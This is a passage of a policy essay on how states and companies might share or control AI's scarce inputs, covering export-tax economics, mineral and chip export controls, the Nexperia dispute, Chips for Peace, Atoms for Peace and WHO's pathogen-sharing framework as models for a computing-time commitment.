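Suppose a state is the only supplier of a material whose domestic price is *c*. It taxes exports, so foreigners pay a higher price *P* and the state collects *P* − *c* on each unit. If it raises *P* by 1%, it collects an extra 1% of *P* on each unit it still sells. But it also loses *e*% of its sales, where *e* is the elasticity of foreign demand, and the tax on those units. Its income is highest when the gain equals the loss, that is, when *P* = *e*(*P* − *c*). The best tax is therefore 1/(*e* − 1) of the domestic price, which is 100% if the elasticity is 2 and 25% if it is 5.

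The following table assumes that the material costs $100 at home and that foreigners would buy 1,000 units a year without a tax:

| Export tax | Foreign price | Units sold at *e* = 2 | Tax income at *e* = 2 | Units sold at *e* = 5 | Tax income at *e* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $125 | 640 | $16,000 | 328 | $8,200 |
| 50% | $150 | 444 | $22,200 | 132 | $6,600 |
| 100% | $200 | 250 | $25,000 | 31 | $3,100 |
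| 200% | $300 | 111 | $22,200 | 4 | $800 |

The formula assumes that the domestic price stays the same however much the country exports, and that no buyer retaliates. It works only if the elasticity is above 1. Below that, the state can keep raising the tax and earning more until buyers start to react more strongly. Demand for gallium may be this inelastic for short periods, because gallium is a tiny part of the cost of the products that contain it.

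An export quota affects the price in the same way. If foreign demand had an elasticity of 2 and the state let only 250 units leave the country, foreigners would bid the price up to $200. The extra $100 per unit would go to whichever companies had the right to export, unless the state taxed them or auctioned the rights.

Substitution raises the elasticity over time, because buyers can redesign their products or recycle more and competitors can open new mines. The elasticity is also higher when the holder's market share is smaller. Suppose that a 1% price rise makes buyers worldwide purchase 0.75% less and rival producers supply 2% more. A holder that sells 75 of every 100 units then loses 0.75 units to lower demand and 0.5 to rivals, or about 1.7% of its sales. A holder that sells only 50 loses 0.75 units to lower demand and 1 to rivals, or 3.5% of its sales. The best tax therefore drops from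 150% to 40% as the holder's share falls from 75% to 50%, even if buyers and rivals respond to prices as before.

High taxes therefore bring in money but also encourage the substitution that makes them less profitable. If a holder charges 100% for five years, and buyers respond by finding alternatives that raise the elasticity from 2 to 5, its best possible income falls from $25,000 a year to $8,200. If it charges 25% instead, and buyers do not look for alternatives, it keeps earning $16,000 a year. The high tax earns more in total for almost eleven years, after which the lower tax has earned more. A government that needs money now, or expects to lose its position anyway, will prefer the high tax.

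A holder that chooses restraint also has to convince buyers that the restraint will last. Buyers decide whether to pay for a new refinery based on the prices they expect in ten years, and a government can easily break a promise it has made only to itself. An agreement that gave buyers a say over export limits would be more believable. The holder would lose some leverage immediately, but buyers would have less reason to erode the rest by developing other sources. This argument is stronger for gallium than for EUV machines, because newcomers would need much longer to replace the machines.

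### Machines and factories

The Netherlands has received little in return for restricting ASML's sales. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes Dutch policy as centred on protecting ASML, even if this means accepting export restrictions aligned with Washington's. Refusing would have been risky because US rules can apply to foreign goods made with American technology, and ASML develops and builds its EUV light sources in San Diego.

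The Dutch government cares about who formally decides on exports. In September 2024 it extended its own licensing to two older lithography models, so ASML needed a Dutch licence instead of an American one to ship them. This had little effect on which machines could go to China, but it put the decision back under Dutch law.

South Korea has bargained more openly. The Elcano Royal Institute reports that South Korean companies limited memory sales to China and upgrades to their Chinese plants after direct pressure from Washington. In November 2025 Seoul promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. In return it got lower tariffs, a promise that its chips would face tariffs no worse than those on chips from comparable exporters, and American support for building nuclear-powered submarines. Samsung and SK Hynix still need American approval to send equipment to their own factories in China,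 and the approval they received for 2026 covers only that year.

Taiwan wants protection most of all, which makes it reluctant to move production abroad. Taiwanese officials want TSMC's foreign plants to stay behind the newest processes at home, so that other countries continue to need the island. In late 2025 the US commerce secretary proposed that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. Taiwan's vice premier said her government would not agree. In January 2026 the two governments announced a deal in which Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in the United States and most Taiwanese goods would face a 15% tariff.

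The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have not given any international body a say over their exports, but all three accept a lot of American influence over them. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers after the United States introduced new restrictions in November 2026. Joint supervision might give the three states more influence than they have today, because they would get a vote on rules that the United States now largely sets, and the United States might not want it for the same reason.

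### China's refined minerals

China put seven rare earths under export licensing in April 2025. That October it greatly widened the controls, adding some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology (Reuters, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The October rules also covered foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value (Tom's Hardware, *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*, 2025). Chinese officials could therefore have held up a machine that a Dutch company was selling to a Taiwanese one.

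Three weeks later Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return, the United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist, according to the law firm Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). The article also reports that China paused its tighter rules on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China thus agreed to supply minerals in exchange for relief from American controls and tariffs.

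On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October rules, but only until 10 January 2027. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. Exporters of these minerals still need ordinary licences, and China still bans sales to the US military, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). On 25 November the US announced plans for new tariffs, including 20% on Chinese goods. China's commerce ministry called for talks and reserved the right to respond.

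China has accepted no outside say over these controls. Its commerce ministry suspended them by announcement and can restore them the same way. This lets China threaten to restore them before each round of talks, but a buyer who is sure of supply for only two months has a strong reason to pay for a refinery elsewhere. The controls therefore weaken China's position somewhat even while they are suspended.

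That drawback will take years to become serious. When China first paused the gallium ban, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that no Western refining project would reach scale within twelve months. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks some dependence on Chinese refining will last at least a decade. An offer to share control would have to give China more than it can get by renewing its threats every few months, and the obvious thing to offer is lasting access to advanced chips.

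### Nexperia, a company in two jurisdictions

China has used the same method with finished chips. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. It processes wafers in Europe and sends many of them to a Chinese factory for the final steps. It does not make AI chips, but its production is split between two states in the same way.

In late September 2025 the Dutch government took effective control of the chipmaker Nexperia on national security grounds, and an Amsterdam court soon suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop making some cars. China lifted the export ban after the Trump–Xi meeting, and in November the Dutch government gave up control as a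 "show of goodwill".

By then Nexperia had split, and its Chinese units had stopped following instructions from headquarters. Headquarters accused them of not paying for wafers, and they accused headquarters of interrupting shipments. The Chinese side has since been qualifying domestic wafer suppliers, so the Dutch side is losing its leverage. In August 2026 a Chinese court froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029, according to *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

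*Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported in November that Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants. The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

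Either state could stop Nexperia's production, but neither alone could make the whole company work. The two states had not agreed on which court would decide a dispute, or that neither would seize the part of the company on its territory. Anyone planning a jointly owned chip company would need to settle both points in advance.

### Cobalt and nickel

Cobalt and nickel go mainly into batteries and steel, and matter much less to AI than gallium or rare earths. But the governments of the two largest producers have recently tried to raise prices by limiting supply, and the results are some of the best evidence on the export-tax dilemma.

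The Democratic Republic of Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt. It stopped exports in February 2025, after oversupply pushed prices to a nine-year low, and replaced the ban with quotas in October. The limit for 2026 and 2027 is 96,600 tonnes a year, slightly less than half the country's 2024 output. Investing News Network's *DRC Reinstates Export Ban to Boost Cobalt Prices* (2026) reports that mining companies get 87,000 tonnes, divided according to past exports, and a state reserve gets the rest. The price rose from about $21,000 a tonne in early 2025 to more than $56,000 at the start of 2026.

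Semafor's *DR Congo’s cobalt quotas force miners to stockpile, pivot, or pause* (2026) cites modelling by S&P Global, which suggests that the quotas could make Congo's cobalt exports worth about 24% more in 2027 than in 2024. If a country can earn more by selling half as much, the elasticity of demand it faces is below 1, at least for a while. But part of the rise may be a recovery from unusually low prices.

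Early signs suggested that buyers would not stay dependent. S&P Global's *Congo's export quotas squeeze cobalt supply as Indonesia's ramps up* (2025) warned that high prices were encouraging competitors, recycling and batteries without cobalt. Indonesia, which produces cobalt along with nickel, could raise its output from about 38,000 tonnes in 2025 to 67,000 in 2027. The quotas also left cobalt piling up in Congo. The Chinese company CMOC planned to produce up to 120,000 tonnes there in 2026 but could export only 31,200. Glencore instead cut its cobalt output and turned to copper.

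The price of cobalt began to fall again in June 2026. Congo's regulator blamed slower consumption, growing stocks and speculation, and on 30 November it suspended all cobalt exports until further notice. The order covers even cargoes that had permission but had not left the country, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The regulator plans to review the suspension after four months. The quotas had kept prices high for less than a year before the government thought it needed a stronger measure, and manufacturers now have another reason to avoid Congolese cobalt.

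Congo also wants refineries. In June its government banned exports of unprocessed copper and cobalt concentrates (ABC Color's *La RDC activa la suspensión de exportaciones de cobalto*, 2026). It has looked to the United States for investment and security. Under a December 2025 agreement, Congo lists mining assets in a Strategic Asset Reserve, and American investors have the right to make the first offer for them (IEA's *DRC-US Strategic Partnership Agreement*). The United States promised to support security reforms, and UG Diplomat reports that the two governments would explore a separate defence memorandum.

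A steering committee of five Congolese and five American officials oversees the reserve. The advocacy group Public Citizen calls the reserve essentially a shopping list for US companies (*Critical Minerals and Contested Sovereignty Inside the U.S.–DRC Agreement*). Congo's mines minister, Louis Watum, insisted that his country "has not sold anything at all" and that investors must follow its mining code (TRT Afrika's *DR Congo denies handing over its mineral wealth in Trump peace deal*). Congo has accepted more outside involvement in who invests in its mines than most states that hold scarce inputs would. But its regulator still decides how much cobalt leaves the country, and used that power in November without waiting for the market to recover.

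Indonesia set out to build a nickel-processing industry before it tried to raise prices. It banned exports of nickel ore in 2020, and Chinese-backed companies came to build smelters. Its share of the world's nickel supply rose from 31.5% in 2020 to about 60% in 2024, according to The Independent's *Indonesia tightens control on nickel as the US and China scramble* (2026). The extra supply caused a two-year fall in prices that closed mines in Australia and New Caledonia. The lower prices also hurt Indonesia's income, but the mine closures left buyers with fewer alternatives.

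The government then began to cut supply. It set the 2026 ore quota at 260 to 270 million tonnes, down from 379 million in 2025, although output in 2025 was below the quota. The largest mine, Weda Bay, initially received 12 million tonnes instead of 42 million. The Business Times' *World’s biggest nickel mine in Indonesia told to cut output* (2026) reports that the site has had to import ore from the Philippines. In August, Reuters' *Indonesian nickel miner group says 2026 production quota additions to be granted* (2026) said only smelters short of ore would get more.

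Indonesia got its smelters but not the complete electric-car industry it had hoped for. Many Chinese carmakers have switched to batteries that need little or no nickel, and closing foreign mines could not prevent this because the substitute was a different battery design.

In early 2026 Indonesia agreed to relax restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States and, in some cases, to treat American investors no worse than domestic ones. In return, the United States cut a threatened 32% tariff to 19%, though a US Supreme Court ruling against Trump's tariffs could affect how the deal works (Associated Press' *A new U.S. trade deal with Indonesia secures fossil fuels* (2026)). Indonesia's ban on exporting raw nickel ore remains in force, according to Mondaq's *DSI's Centralised Export Regime* (2026). Indonesia has therefore let another state influence some of its export rules but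 still sets its mining quotas alone.

### Land and power in the Gulf

The Gulf states offer developers energy, land and money. Many other countries could do the same, so the Gulf states have less leverage than a holder of rare earths. They mostly use it to ask for chips. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's then-newest chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

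The UAE has also moved away from Chinese technology. The Elcano Royal Institute sees a place among Washington's close technology partners as the UAE's reward for doing so. On 15 November 2026, the UAE and Qatar were among ten states that signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*.

The Gulf states have gone further than most other states that hold the inputs in accepting foreign conditions on what happens in their territory. A government that already lets an American agency require reports on its data centres could probably accept similar requirements from a joint body. But it accepts the American requirements to get chips, and would have little reason to continue if it could get equally good chips without conditions.

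### The planned Philippine hub

The Philippines joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply coalition, in April 2026. Its government plans a hub of about 1,600 hectares in New Clark City, north of Manila, to process minerals and make components for chips and AI. Philippine senators heard at a hearing in August that the hub could bring about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, along with advanced chipmaking technology (Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*). The analysis also argues that Manila could use the hub to seek stronger defence commitments against China in the South China Sea.

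The United States and the Philippines are still negotiating how much say the United States would have over the hub. In early November the Philippines was waiting for a US response to a draft, and the two sides had not settled the hub's governance (Daily Tribune's *Philippines awaits US response on Pax Silica deal, Palace says* (2026)). Philippine officials expect the agreement to explicitly preserve Philippine sovereignty and to give foreign staff no diplomatic immunity, according to HeadTopics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026). They also say the hub will have no data centres. Trump visited Manila in mid-November without signing the agreement, which Philippine trade officials still hoped to conclude by the end of the year.

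The site includes land that the Aeta, an Indigenous people, claim as their ancestral domain. The state authority developing New Clark City estimates that about 200 people live in one affected area, and the government promises them new homes and money if they have to move. Aeta leader Petronila Capiz-Muñoz said the authority had given her community until December, and that the community learned about the hub from social media (Daily Tribune's *Groups, Aeta community launch anti-Pax Silica network* (2026)).

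Electricity is another concern. The authority's head estimates that the hub will need about 3 gigawatts and says most of it will be solar. If the hub ran constantly, it would use about 26 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as the country's service sector used in 2024, according to Mongabay's *America's AI ambitions threaten Indigenous lands in the Philippines*. Opponents ask how much farmland the solar panels will cover and why households should not get the electricity.

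At least 70 organisations had joined a network against the project by the time of Trump's visit, when people protested in several cities. Human Rights Watch counted at least 245 arrests around the summit, according to *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal* (Smith, 2026), which also notes that the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty in 1991 that would have kept American military bases in the country. Trade undersecretary Ceferino Rodolfo said the protests were making some investors nervous, according to Gulf News' *Pax Silica*. Even a government with full legal authority over a site can be unable to offer investors certainty about it.

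Diwa Guinigundo, a former central bank official, wants Manila to insist on technology transfer, local suppliers, extra power and water, and Philippine jurisdiction. He argues in Daily Tribune's *Guinigundo urges Philippine terms in Pax Silica deal* (2026) that the coalition's growing membership should give Manila more confidence in negotiations. The growth could also reduce that confidence, because each new member is another place where investors could build. Manila's strongest bargaining advantages are its minerals, its experienced electronics workers and its location near Taiwan, which few other members can match. Smith wants the government to publish the draft so that Filipinos can judge what it is offering in exchange.

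## What developers, chipmakers and states without chips want

Governments can agree to share AI's inputs, but companies own nearly all the chips and the factories that make them. Most states have neither a chip industry nor a mineral that chipmakers depend on. An agreement would need the cooperation of both the companies and these states, because companies can challenge it in court and these states can let traders resell chips to buyers the agreement excludes.

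### Developers

In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "out of GPUs" (the graphics processors that run most AI models) and would release GPT-4.5 in stages. Large developers have since tried to secure chips years in advance. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to draw 6 gigawatts of power. In return, AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each if the two companies met certain targets. The same month, Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's TPU chips, and OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix as it sought 900,000 memory wafers a month.

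A developer with such contracts already has priority for chips. If governments allocated scarce chips by formula, it might lose chips it had ordered to a rival without a contract. Measures that increase supply suit it better. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to create a reserve of copper, aluminium and processed rare earths for building AI infrastructure. A mineral stockpile owned by several states could serve the same purpose without affecting OpenAI's chip orders.

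Developers also want to keep their models secret. In May 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The limits give it more time to notice a theft. A measuring device that an inspector connected inside the data centre might open a way around these limits, so Anthropic would want to examine it first. Shutting down chips for an inspection would also be expensive. If 100,000 chips lose $400 million in value a year, as in the earlier example of a computing reserve, a week's pause would waste nearly $8 million.

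Developers' views on export controls depend on whom the controls affect. Anthropic supported the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, which would have capped chip exports to most countries, and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that buyers in capped countries could get without a licence. Microsoft wanted the caps removed because they covered countries where it sells cloud services, such as Poland and India. Yet Microsoft and Amazon later reportedly backed the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make American chipmakers serve US customers before selling to China. An agreement that let China buy advanced chips in exchange for inspections would therefore deprive American developers of an advantage that some of them have lobbied to keep.

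### Chipmakers

Chipmakers sell to competing developers, so they gain from having more buyers. Nvidia opposed both the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the $50 billion Chinese market was effectively closed to American companies. The government promised licences in July and in August asked for 15% of the revenue in return. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

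Nvidia has also resisted outside control over its designs. After Chinese officials questioned it about possible back doors in the H20 chip, it published a statement in August 2025 calling back doors and remote "kill switches" a danger to security. That December it said it had built software that could show a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it. A register that relied on location checks would need to make them compulsory.

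TSMC is concerned about how much responsibility it would bear. It warned in its April 2025 annual report that its position in the supply chain limits what it can know about the final users of its chips. If a common body held TSMC responsible for tracing those users, the company would depend on chip designers, server makers and distributors for most of the records.

### States without chips

The diffusion rule gave ten EU members unrestricted access to AI chips and capped access for the other seventeen. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, within four months of its announcement and before companies had to comply. The United States decided on its own both to limit some of its allies' access and to drop the limit.

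Suppliers can also cut off computing services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian company Rosneft, after the EU put Nayara under sanctions. Nayara had broken no Indian law. It sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week later. Those services were email and other office software, but a company that rented AI chips from a foreign cloud provider could be cut off in the same way.

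Some governments have responded by bringing chips onto their own territory. India's government has arranged access to more than 38,000 GPUs, which start-ups and researchers can rent for about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. In April 2025 African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion AI fund, partly to pay for computing infrastructure. OpenAI offers to help partner countries build data centres at home. A local data centre is harder for a foreign supplier to switch off. But its owner still needs new chips every few years, and OpenAI would still control its own models.

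### What joint control could offer companies and what it could cost them

Common rules might spare chipmakers some of the sudden changes that Nvidia faced with the H20. If the main holder states had to agree before changing a licence requirement, a company could plan production further ahead. Under such a rule, the South Korean and Taiwanese governments might at least have warned their chipmakers of the US restrictions of November 2026. States with joint control could also help a developer in a crisis, for example by releasing gallium from a common stock. Large developers would value this less than small ones, because they can already pay for priority.

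Disclosure in a chip register would hurt developers, because competitors could estimate their plans from the entries. Quotas would hurt developers more than chipmakers. A cap on chip sales would raise prices, as an export quota does, and chipmakers would keep the extra income on each chip unless governments taxed it.

Competition law is a further risk. Companies that agree to limit output or divide up customers normally break American and European law. In the 2000s Samsung and Hynix, now SK Hynix, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing memory prices, and Micron escaped prosecution by cooperating. These three companies now make all the high-bandwidth memory, so they would risk breaking these laws if they met to discuss how to share out a shortage. Governments can reduce the risk by giving the orders themselves or by passing an exemption, as the US Congress did for oil companies that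 take part in the International Energy Agency's emergency plans. An agreement on chips would need similar protection in every country where the companies could face a lawsuit.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes giving states access to AI in exchange for restraint. The United States and its democratic allies would start the agreement because together they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Most other states could join if they accepted three commitments.

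Members would regulate frontier AI at home under common standards aimed only at preventing global catastrophes. The members that profit most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South. All members would keep high-risk AI away from outsiders through export controls, better protection of model weights and possibly security features in chips. The shared benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation, and denying outsiders the technology would keep them from undercutting members with laxer rules.

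O'Keefe wants the states that would receive the benefits to help decide what they are. They could choose cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity reserved for running them, training or cash. In the podcast interview *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja, 2024), he suggested building data centres for running models in the recipient countries, because these can be much smaller than the ones used for training. He also argued that copying a finished model costs very little, so sharing AI is easier than dividing a fixed amount of metal from the seabed. However, running the copies still takes chips and electricity, which are scarce.

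The proposal would leave sovereignty largely intact. O'Keefe doubts that states would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. A central organisation would publish the standards, and members would write them into their own laws. The organisation's experts and other member states would check compliance, as at the IAEA, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

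O'Keefe admits that this works best if private companies develop AI and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that builds its own systems, or sees its leading company as a security asset, may be lenient. He also worries that recipients could leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights they received.

### What leading states would gain

*Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a commentary in the JOLT Digest of Harvard's law and technology journal, supports the proposal but questions what the United States would gain by sharing its most advanced technology. Recipients might give nothing back or, at worst, use the technology against the United States or its allies. The commentary argues that if the United States does not make the offer, China could make a similar one and build its own alliance.

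Other replies are based on profit and security. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a suggestion by Dennis and others that sharing may attract leading states that want more of the world market. Belfield compares AI misuse in the Global South to a biosafety failure there, since either can endanger rich countries too. He also sees a moral case for sharing, but notes that many international agreements look more like deals.

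The argument about China depends on what China can offer. As long as export controls leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips, China can give away models more easily than large amounts of computing power. The market-share argument is a better reason to sell AI abroad than to give it away, and companies already sell it abroad without an agreement.

How much leading states gain from a deal also depends on what the recipient promises. Most states without chips could not train a frontier model anyway, so their promise not to train one is worth little. Leading states would gain much more from a promise to stop traders from reselling chips, or to turn away developers who want to escape regulation elsewhere. They would therefore gain most from a deal with countries that have large ports or data centres, and would have little selfish reason to be generous to a poor country that has neither.

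### Atoms for Peace and India's 1974 test

O'Keefe took his title from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's speech at the United Nations in December 1953. The United States then helped dozens of countries acquire research reactors in return for promises to use them peacefully. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a reactor on similar terms. The United States provided the heavy water it needed, and the reactor became known as CIRUS.

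India promised both countries that it would use their contributions only for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured a right to international inspections. India built its own plant to separate plutonium from the CIRUS reactor's used fuel. In 1971 Canada warned that it would reconsider its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied material or equipment for an explosive device. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied having broken its promise.

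Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in 1976, but India kept the reactor and ran it until 2010. The main suppliers formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group made IAEA inspection of all a buyer's nuclear activities a general condition of supply, but it exempted India in 2008.

Most countries that received reactors under Atoms for Peace never built a bomb, although many had other reasons not to. The Indian case shows the danger of supplying lasting equipment in return for a promise that the two sides understand differently and nobody checks. "Peaceful use" would be even harder to define for AI, because the same model can help design a vaccine or a weapon.

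Chips would give the supplier more leverage than a reactor did. India ran the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor for 36 years after its 1974 nuclear test, while a country that lost its chip supply would fall behind within about five years. Stolen or copied model weights are a worse problem, since a supplier can't recall them and they don't wear out. A chip agreement could therefore let recipients run models locally without giving them an unprotected copy of the weights, though that requires security features that a determined state might defeat.

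### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia refused to share samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization (WHO). Companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia feared it could not afford. The dispute led WHO's members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under the framework, states share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive the samples must give WHO something in return.

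Contracts under the framework bind companies, although the framework does not bind states. The 2011 model contract, WHO's *SMTA 2*, requires makers of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six options. They can donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it, or reserve at least that share for WHO at affordable prices. WHO can negotiate either figure between 5 and 20%. The other options are to donate or reserve antivirals, or to license technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Disputes that talks fail to settle go to binding arbitration.

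WHO also keeps a chain of custody for the samples. A public online system records each transfer, and a notice with each shipment tells the recipient that it must sign a contract, according to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*. The recipient may pass samples only to others that have signed one.

*Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, 2026) reports that by July 2026 WHO had 17 contracts with companies expected to make 87% of the world's pandemic flu vaccine. The contracts secure about 11% of expected world production, or at most 940 million doses in the first year, enough for one dose for roughly one person in nine. Rawlings and her co-authors work for WHO, which runs the programme.

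WHO has not called for any of these doses, because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. The framework's practical benefits have instead come from companies' annual payments, which total more than $350 million and have supported preparations in 86 countries. Of the 48 countries that received help with their medicine regulators, 47 licensed at least one Covid-19 vaccine during that pandemic. *Balancing Innovation and Equity* says the payments are not obligatory, though most manufacturers make them. It also reports that some companies are frustrated because they feel they have too little influence over how WHO spends the money.

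The contracts have a serious weakness, which Rawlings and colleagues acknowledge. A government could use its export rules to stop a company from shipping the doses it owes. Rich vaccine-producing countries restricted exports during Covid-19, which hindered COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme.

Technology has also weakened the exchange, because a company may be able to develop a vaccine from a virus's genetic sequence without receiving a sample. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that the framework addresses sequences but leaves them out of its definition of the materials that require a contract. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about whether WHO has had as much bargaining power as its members expected.

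### The talks on a wider pathogen agreement

WHO's members are trying to extend this exchange to other diseases. The Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, sets a target for each participating manufacturer to make 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO during a pandemic. Manufacturers would donate at least 10% of their production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. The agreement leaves the detailed rules to an annex (The World and Japan Database, 2025), and states cannot begin to sign and ratify it until the annex is finished.

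Negotiations on the annex began in July 2025. They were not finished by the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and WHO asked the Assembly for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. A July round also ended without consensus. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. WHO could then hardly ask companies for vaccines in return, because it would not know which ones had used the data.

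In September, most developing-country groups called for binding contracts with pharmaceutical manufacturers. The EU opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator has criticised what he calls a "transactional approach" (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, answered that it was normal to want to know what each side had committed to. Negotiators had also not settled whether the PABS annex would exclude flu viruses (Ramakrishnan 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

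African states want countries or regions to keep control of the samples and data. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept the local conditions for access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. The African states asked to discuss this model at the November round (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). That round also ended without an annex, and members now hope to finish in time for the May 2027 Assembly (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). States have agreed on the percentages but not on how to oblige companies to deliver them.

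### A commitment of computing time

A similar contract for AI would commit a cloud company or developer to provide a percentage of the computing capacity it is running. Like the vaccine share, this would grow with the industry. It would also avoid a major drawback of a separate reserve of computing time, because the company would replace old chips as part of its normal business.

The cost depends on the percentage and on how long the company has to provide it. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million AI chips. If their owners committed 1%, they would provide the use of 157,000 chips, worth about $700 million a year at the cost assumed earlier for a reserve, about $4,500 per chip per year. A 10% share would be worth about $7 billion a year. Vaccine makers owe doses only during a pandemic. Similarly, the companies might accept 1% all year for public services and 10% for a few months in an emergency.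 As with vaccines, they could donate half and sell the other half at an affordable price.

WHO has a procedure for declaring a pandemic, but no body declares a computing emergency, so the contract would have to define one. The definition could be, for example, the loss of a certain share of a country's normal computing supply because of an embargo. A country that had run out of money for chips would not qualify, although it could use the year-round share.

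Companies would also need a reason to sign. Vaccine makers accept contracts because they want virus samples, but most states without chips have nothing that every developer needs. They could promise to prevent resale and follow common safety rules, but that would mainly benefit other governments. The holder states would therefore have to make companies take part, for example by requiring a signed contract before granting a chip export licence.

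Enforcement would depend on who broke the agreement. If a company failed to deliver, the common body could take it to arbitration, and courts in most countries would enforce a monetary award. The exporting state could also withhold the company's next licence. If a recipient misused its computing time, the supplier could stop the service within minutes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests closer scrutiny of states that fail to file reports or whose chip use does not match their declarations. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral body, and the state could lose access to shared computing pools.

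Nobody could easily force a supplier's government to let the service continue. As with a computing reserve, that government could promise in advance not to block it. Here the promise would include an exception for cases where a panel that included recipient states had found a violation. The government could still break the promise, so recipients would want capacity from companies in several countries.

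Suppliers would prefer to keep the chips at home, where they can cut off a state that breaks the rules, but states without chips fear this dependence. A small local data centre of the kind O'Keefe suggests would be a compromise. With about a thousand chips, it could keep essential services running through a dispute until the chips became obsolete, but it could not train a frontier model.

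## Coalitions and controls in force in 2026

At the end of 2026, no international body counts AI chips or decides where they go. Governments control chips through national export licences, which they coordinate loosely. About two dozen governments have also joined an American-led coalition whose declarations are not binding. The United States and China have begun to discuss AI accidents. Companies own the chips under all these arrangements, so the table covers only who decides and who inspects.

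| Arrangement | Does it control AI chips? | Who decides | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement (42 states with common lists of sensitive goods) | Only through members' own licences | Each member; changes to the lists need consensus | National authorities |
| US, Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines | No, only the machines that make them | Each government | National authorities |
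| US chip licences | Yes | United States | US officials, exporters and private laboratories |
| Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration | Only through members' own rules | Each member | National authorities |
| China's proposed world AI organisation | No | Not yet settled | Nobody |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | No | Both governments | Nobody |
| Call by twenty countries and the EU for human control of AI | No | No common body exists yet | Nobody |

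### Export licences and the Wassenaar Arrangement

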